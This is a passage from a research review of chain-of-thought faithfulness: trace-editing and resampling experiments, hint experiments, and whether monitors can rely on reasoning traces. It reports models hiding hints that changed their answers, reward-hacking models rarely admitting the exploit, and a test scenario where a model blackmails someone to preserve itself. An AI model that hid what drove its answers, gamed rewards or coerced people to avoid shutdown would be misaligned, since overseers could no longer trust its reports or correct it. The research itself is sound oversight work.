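| A note that the reasoning was hidden | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| A trace for another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last line alone kept accuracy within 2 points of the full trace. For Qwen3-14B, the earlier lines also helped without the last one. On HotpotQA, the full trace added 9.4 points, the last line alone 8.5, and the earlier lines alone 6.5. These gains overlap because a model can often work out the conclusion again from the facts in the earlier lines. The earlier lines barely helped the smaller model on HotpotQA.

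The bottom row shows how strongly a trace can override the passages. When the models were given a trace for another question, their accuracy was far lower than with no trace, even though the passages were still in the prompt.

In a further experiment with four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the correct answer wherever it appeared in the trace with the title of a distractor passage. This made 39.9 to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model and dataset. In 27.5 to 41.8% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the step closest to a supporting sentence made only 5 to 16% of the answers wrong, and paraphrasing the trace had even less effect. The errors therefore came mainly from the false answer rather than from changes to the text in general.

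These results suggest that the answer stage often copies the conclusion of the trace. The earlier steps may still have been needed to reach that conclusion. For example, a model may need to write "Marta Rinaldi directed *The Salt Road*" to conclude that the director was born in Italy, and then need only that conclusion to answer. In that case, changing the conclusion would change the answer, but hiding the earlier step once the conclusion is written would not.

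The tests of the last line cannot show whether the answer depends on the stated steps, because they edit a finished trace and don't let the model write a new conclusion. The researchers did find that removing distractors helps most when it is done before the model writes its trace. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0 with distractors present throughout, 39.5 when they were removed only at answer time, and 47.0 when they were also absent while it wrote the trace. This suggests that the model does much of the work of reaching the answer by the time it finishes the trace. It could do that work through the written steps or internally as it reads the passages. Changing an early step and letting the model write the rest, as Lanham and colleagues did, is a more direct test of whether the steps matter.

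### Traces A and D under the same edits

Traces A and D have the same wording, but D's model answered from memory. Suppose A's model follows whatever trace it receives and D's model ignores it. The table shows how these two models would respond to four edits, and how a third would respond that also ignores the trace but answers by rereading the passages.

| Edit | A's model | D's model | Rereads the passages |
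|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after its first step and ask for the answer | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Change the first step to "Paolo Conti directed *The Salt Road*" and let the model continue | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Make the same change after changing Conti's birthplace in P3 to Munich, Germany | Germany | Italy | Italy |
| Change the conclusion to "born in Switzerland" and ask for the answer | Switzerland | Italy | Italy |

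Truncation does not separate the models, because A's model can still find Rinaldi's birthplace in P2. Naming Conti as the director does not separate them either. A's model follows the mistake to Milan, which is also in Italy. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that its reasoning had no effect. An inserted mistake is informative only if following it leads to a different answer. With Conti's birthplace moved to Munich, A's model answers "Germany" and the other two do not. (A more careful version of A's model might notice that P1 names Rinaldi and correct the mistake.)

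None of these edits separates memory from rereading, because both give "Italy" every time. That takes an edit to Rinaldi's birthplace in P2.

Changing the conclusion can also give the wrong impression. A less extreme version of D's model might produce "Italy" from memory, write a trace to match, and then copy its answer from the last line. If an experimenter changed that line to "Switzerland", the answer would change too, and the trace would seem essential. But if the experimenter changed Conti's birthplace to Munich in the first step, the model would still write "Italy" as its conclusion. Only the second edit shows that the early steps did not determine the conclusion.

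An answer's dependence on a trace also doesn't show that the trace is true. In the conflicts where gpt-oss-20b gave the invented answer from its trace, the answer depended on a trace that the passages in the prompt contradicted. Trace B's first step is another example if its model really mistook Conti for the director. Training a model to rely more on its trace would make such errors more harmful unless the steps also became more accurate.

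### Three objections to editing traces

*Steps can be redundant.* If a trace states a fact twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, as with masking one copy of a fact in a long document. A model can also write the deleted step again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, handled this by *resampling*. They cut a trace just before a step, had the model write new continuations, and kept intervening until the step's content no longer appeared anywhere. A step's *resilience* is the number of interventions this takes. They then measured how much the outcome changed when the content was absent.

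The main test was a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four interventions, and losing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. Losing sentences that laid out the blackmail plan had more effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important under a simpler measure that ignored reappearing content. Resampling therefore handles repeated steps well, though it takes many runs. It would not remove a fact that the model can still read in a retrieved passage.

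*Edited text can be unnatural.* A model may ignore a sentence that it would never have written, or treat it as an error to correct. Macar and colleagues compared sentences that were handwritten, or borrowed from other traces, with sentences that the model had produced at the same point. To get the model's own sentences, they sampled many continuations and picked those with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Older studies that found small effects from artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

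This objection is weaker against the conflict experiment, because each model wrote the conflicting traces itself, from passages that supported them. It is stronger against the swapped answers, where a film title could replace a person's name. But many answers changed, whereas a model that ignored odd text would have kept its correct answer. The odd text may also have caused some errors, since more answers became wrong than switched to the inserted title.

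Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a faithful explanation must match the process inside the model and the tests only compare outputs for different inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. They also object to tests that insert mistakes into the trace. If a model can answer from the question alone, it may ignore a mistake because it doesn't need the trace, so the test cannot show whether the model is being faithful to its reasoning or to the question.

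The second complaint is fair, and supplying passages makes it more serious. The first is right about what the tests leave open, but the tests are still informative. If an experimenter changes only the trace and the answer changes, the trace affected the answer in that run, whatever happened inside the model. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two outputs, but it doesn't show that the model used the step for the reason the trace gives. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They had no independent way to observe the model's reasoning, and they meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to certify that a trace is faithful.

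Another reply is to try the tests on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited the information stored in models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, Rihanna is stored as a researcher in one version and as a lawyer in another. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that fits one is unfaithful to the other. A useful test should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

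One study applied seven tests, including truncation and inserted mistakes, to four tasks, one of which had 200 questions that required several facts. All seven tests often did no better than chance, though scores on a continuous scale worked better than pass-or-fail verdicts. The study shows that researchers can check these tests against a known answer. However, its main experiments used only two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and changed the models' beliefs mostly by adding statements to the prompt. They also used explanations that the models had not written, so some of the failures may come from unnatural text.

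The failures make a single faithfulness score hard to trust, especially for comparing explanations. They are less of a problem for a finding like that of Li and colleagues, who report which of two answers a model gave and don't use this to score how well the trace describes the model's internal process.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

Since these experiments need many extra runs, it would be convenient if a person or an LLM judge could pick out the decisive steps by reading the trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this for maths problems. They measured the importance of a step by having the original model complete the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

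importance = P(same final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | trace before the step)

In one solution, the remark "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. A similar, later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to find a sign error.

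The researchers called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of the steps written by their smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, were consequential. They asked judges to find these steps from the text alone and scored the judges on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measurements of each step's importance are noisy, even a perfect judge would get only about 0.5 to 0.65. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of that.

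Training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong solutions and 0.07 to 0.10 on correct ones. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important, 55 to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8 to 16% in correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this difference is superficial, because wrong solutions often go wrong in the line that gives the answer, which is easy to spot.

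A judge that can tell whether a passage supports a step may therefore still be unable to tell whether the answer depended on that step. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot rate causal faithfulness by reading an explanation, although the experiment did not test human readers.

Importance can also be zero for a logically necessary step, if the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression that it can reliably solve. Trace A would probably give the same result. If A's model identifies Rinaldi from P1 in nearly every run, writing "Marta Rinaldi directed *The Salt Road*" hardly changes its chance of answering "Italy", even though it uses that fact to find her birthplace. An importance of zero means that the step was predictable or had no effect, and replacing it with a false step would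 help to tell which.

### Faithful reasoning and correct answers

A model can rely on parts of its trace that the written argument does not use. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (a different team from the one behind *Beyond the Answer*), measured this. A language model first marks which earlier steps are logically needed for each later step and for the answer. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's word probabilities depend on those steps and on the rest of the trace. With D₂ for the dependence on the needed steps and D₁ for the additional dependence on the rest,

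unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose a trace presents its answer as following from steps 2 and 3, but the model's choice of answer also depends heavily on a side remark in step 1. The remark adds to D₁, so the unfaithfulness score rises. This tests whether the trace shows how its parts influence one another, and the result can be wrong if the language model misreads the argument.

Across five models, two sets of maths problems and 2WikiMultihopQA, unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA tended to have higher unfaithfulness than right ones when the researchers scored only the step from trace to answer, but lower unfaithfulness when they scored the whole trace. On the maths problems, both differences were reversed.

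Unfaithfulness in the step from trace to answer correlated positively with uncertainty about the wording of the answer for every model and dataset, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. This may be because a model draws on more of the surrounding text when the stated steps leave the answer uncertain, but the study did not test this.

Liu and colleagues also removed every step that did not lead to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Many of the removed steps are therefore unnecessary once the trace is complete, although they may have helped the model write the steps that remained.

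The small accuracy gains from VERITAS, CRAFT and GRACE are therefore no reason to expect that a more accurate model will describe its reasoning more faithfully. An operator who needs the answer to depend on the stated steps has to test that separately.

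## Hint experiments: influences the reasoning does not mention

To find influences that a model leaves out of its trace, researchers add an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Editing a trace can't reveal these omissions, though it can show whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

1. The model answers a question, usually a multiple-choice one.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
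3. The experimenters keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. They check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Most papers call this a faithfulness rate, but "acknowledgement rate" describes it better.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced hint experiments in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They attributed suggested answers to supposed experts, or put the correct option in the same position in every example question. These hints systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their stated reasoning.

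In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

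### Later models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models on 498 MMLU and GPQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests the increase came from more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possibly an update to the model.

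The table compares the judge with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
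| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint. A trace can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and the phrase search counts any such mention. Rates from studies that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

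Some of the changed answers may also be unrelated to the hint. With the earlier-conversation hint, the answer changed in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If 4% of the runs, or 239, would have moved to the hinted answer anyway because the model was unsure, those runs would have no influence to acknowledge. The acknowledgement rate among the other 411 changed answers would then be about 56%, not 35.5%. Asking each question twice without a hint would show how often this happens.

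Users often see only the final response, which mentions the hint much less often than the trace does. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the same gap would appear if the final responses gave only an answer and a short justification.

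### Unmentioned influences on answers from documents

In a retrieval system, the documents can contain the hint. Suppose the search for *The Salt Road* also returns P4, a page headed "Official Film Registry" that names Paolo Conti as the director, and P3 now gives Conti's birthplace as Munich, Germany. The model writes, "Conti directed *The Salt Road* (P4). Conti was born in Munich, Germany (P3). So the director was born in Germany."

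A passage supports each of the first two steps, and together the steps establish the answer. But P1 names Marta Rinaldi as the director, and the trace doesn't explain why the model used P4 instead. The word "official", P4's position ahead of P1, or the presence of Conti's name in the training data may have influenced the choice. This trace omits the reason, while a trace that gave the page's more recent date as the reason, when the date had made no difference, would be false. Checking the steps against P3 and P4 would reveal neither problem.

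The order of retrieved documents can influence a model's answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models biomedical questions with two conflicting documents. Reversing their order changed 11.4 to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model, and all six models were more accurate when the correct document came first.

The evidence on apparent authority comes from questions without retrieval. In one example from *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when a source described as 20% reliable chose another option, but switched when the source was described as 90% reliable. In an example from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model changed its answer only when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source". These are single cases, so they don't show how common the effect is.

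The influence of memory is harder to isolate. *MemoReason* found that when the supplied document could not answer a question, models answered anyway slightly more often if the document was about real facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results cover only the answers and do not measure whether the traces disclosed the influence. The hint experiments that do examine traces use multiple-choice questions or requests for opinions, so their disclosure rates may not apply to factual questions with retrieved passages.

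The closest test is by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open models tasks on contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with text that revealed the user's preference. The same text came either in the user's message or as a tool result, which is also how a search agent receives its passages. A judge then checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

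When the answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to say it had decided to follow the preference if the text came from a tool than if it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary, and retrieved documents are usually more like the raw material. The gap between tool results and user messages can also be measured by the share of answers that followed the preference without saying so. By this measure, telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed because the models became less open about the user's message, not more open about the tool.

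Some of the answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the preference text. But they did not require the answer to change when the preference was reversed. If text from tools influences models less, coincidences will make up a larger share of the matches when the preference appears in that text, which will lower the disclosure rate.

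An experimenter could run a similar test on factual questions by removing the word "official" from P4, or moving P4 to the end, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the original trace should mention the page's status or position.

### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many internal components, and a few sentences cannot record all of it. A trace might therefore omit a hint such as a professor's opinion and still describe other considerations that affected the answer.

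They first reproduced the usual result, with three small models leaving the hint out of at least 80% of the traces in which it had changed the answer. They then tried to show, in four ways, that many of these traces were still faithful.

The first test replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, which often changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the answer changed in 58 of 95 cases on one set of science questions, where the hint was a black square marking an option. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, with the hint in an answer-key tag, it changed in only 1 of 659 cases. With the tag present, those traces appear to have been unnecessary for the answer.

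The second was to train the model to forget the content of a step and then ask for an answer without a trace. Zaman and Srivastava counted a trace as faithful if forgetting any one of its steps changed the answer. At least half of the testable traces from Llama 3.2 3B passed, but far fewer from Gemma 3 4B did. A changed answer shows that the model relied on knowledge the step expresses, but not that writing the step mattered, because the model writes no trace when it answers.

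The third was to sample many traces for each question and estimate the chance that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at k = 16. With the other two hints, it hardly rose for most models as k increased. The researchers think the rise suggests incompleteness, because a model that acknowledges the hint on some attempts may be leaving it out on others. They also argue that random variation would have produced similar curves for all the hints.

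Differences in single-attempt acknowledgement rates alone can explain why acknowledgement rises faster for some hints than others over repeated attempts. If each trace acknowledges the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On one dataset, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17% of single attempts and the answer-key tag in 0.4%. If these rates applied equally to every question, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts would be 95% for the professor hint and 7% for the tag. A user who reads only one trace would still find no acknowledgement of the professor hint 83% of the time.

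The judge in this experiment was also poor at recognizing acknowledgements. Checked against human labels on 100 traces, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, which imply that it found 5 of 16 real acknowledgements and reported 9 that did not exist. Always answering "no" would have been right 84 times, compared with the judge's 80. If errors are independent, a judge that raises false alarms on 11% of traces would report at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts about 84% of the time, even for a model that never acknowledged the hint. The tests that erased traces or unlearned steps are less affected by this problem, because Zaman and Srivastava repeated them using only traces with no hint words and found similar results.

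The fourth was causal mediation analysis, which Paul and colleagues had applied to altered questions. Here the alteration is the hint. The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives the trace it wrote under the hint, but without the hint. With the professor hint, this trace made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three datasets, although it did not mention the professor. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a trace can affect the answer without naming the hint.

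A positive indirect effect doesn't show that the stated reasons mattered, because the model may just copy the conclusion from the trace's last line. The effect would still be positive if the model chose C because of the professor and then invented an argument for it.

Some of the hinted traces contained altered reasoning. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstructions. A careful reader could object to that step without knowing about the hint. But in the *Salt Road* example, the passages support the steps, so the reader has no such reason to object.

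Results from Du and colleagues suggest that a reasoning step can also mention an influence yet have little effect on the answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the narrator, and added a cue that the narrator was not to blame. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, compared with 37% when the cue was absent. Without the cue, 58% of the traces had at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer, compared with 15% with it. The answer was usually almost certain before the model began to reason. A step that mentioned the cue might still describe its influence accurately, even if the step itself had little effect.

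Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a mention of the hint, or the lack of one, does not prove whether the stated steps affected the answer. But the omission still matters. If the word "official" decided between P1 and P4, an operator needs to know that, even if every later step also contributed to the answer.

### Detecting an influence without explaining it

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (a different team from the one that set traces against passages), separate four properties that discussions of visible reasoning often combine:

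- *Reasoning visibility*: an observer has access to some form of the reasoning.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: the trace reflects the internal computation that produced the output. This is a form of causal faithfulness.
- *Behavioral monitorability*: a particular monitor, given the trace or the response, can detect a particular behaviour better than a baseline can.
- *Mechanistic localizability*: researchers can find a compact part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.

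The main example is a hint experiment in which DeepSeek-14B answered 398 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. One question was about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. The model correctly linked it to pilgrimages without the hint, but chose the reconstruction of trade routes when told that the professor favoured that answer.

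GPT-5.4 then acted as a monitor and correctly distinguished 11 of the changed answers from 11 unchanged ones. However, it was also given the correct answers. Every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so labeling each wrong answer as changed would also have scored 22 out of 22, without using the trace. The experiment shows that the influence was detectable, but not that the trace helped to detect it.

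To look for the mechanism, Li and colleagues copied internal activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after copying activations, R is 0.5. If a site carried the professor's influence, copying activations there should restore more of the preference for the correct answer in the changed cases than in the unchanged ones.

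Seven versions of this test failed to isolate such a site. A scan across layers and word positions found some promising sites, but they did not show a greater effect in the changed cases in further tests, including tests on cases not used to choose them. The influence may be spread widely through the model, or the method may be unsuited to finding it. R also has weaknesses, because the researchers limited it to values between 0 and 1 and its denominator varies between cases. The negative results therefore don't show that the traces are unfaithful.

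The traces are not enough to settle the matter either. Among the cases selected for this analysis, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor. This rate is not comparable with the acknowledgement rates in other hint experiments, because the model had kept its correct answer in about two-thirds of these cases. Even when the answer did change, a trace that mentions the professor may not describe the influence correctly.

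A second study, on finding security flaws in code, shows that a monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Three language models received the code, DeepSeek-14B's trace and answer, and the reference answer. They labeled each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common label. In one case, they accepted a confident explanation of a buffer overflow that could not occur. A person can recognize that error from the code, whether or not the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

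A claim that traces are faithful therefore needs evidence about how the model produced the answer, which a monitor's success or failure cannot provide. Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, but should not show students the trace as an explanation of how the assistant reached its answer. Flagging is also of limited use, because the monitor had the answer key, and a university with the key could find the wrong answers without the monitor.
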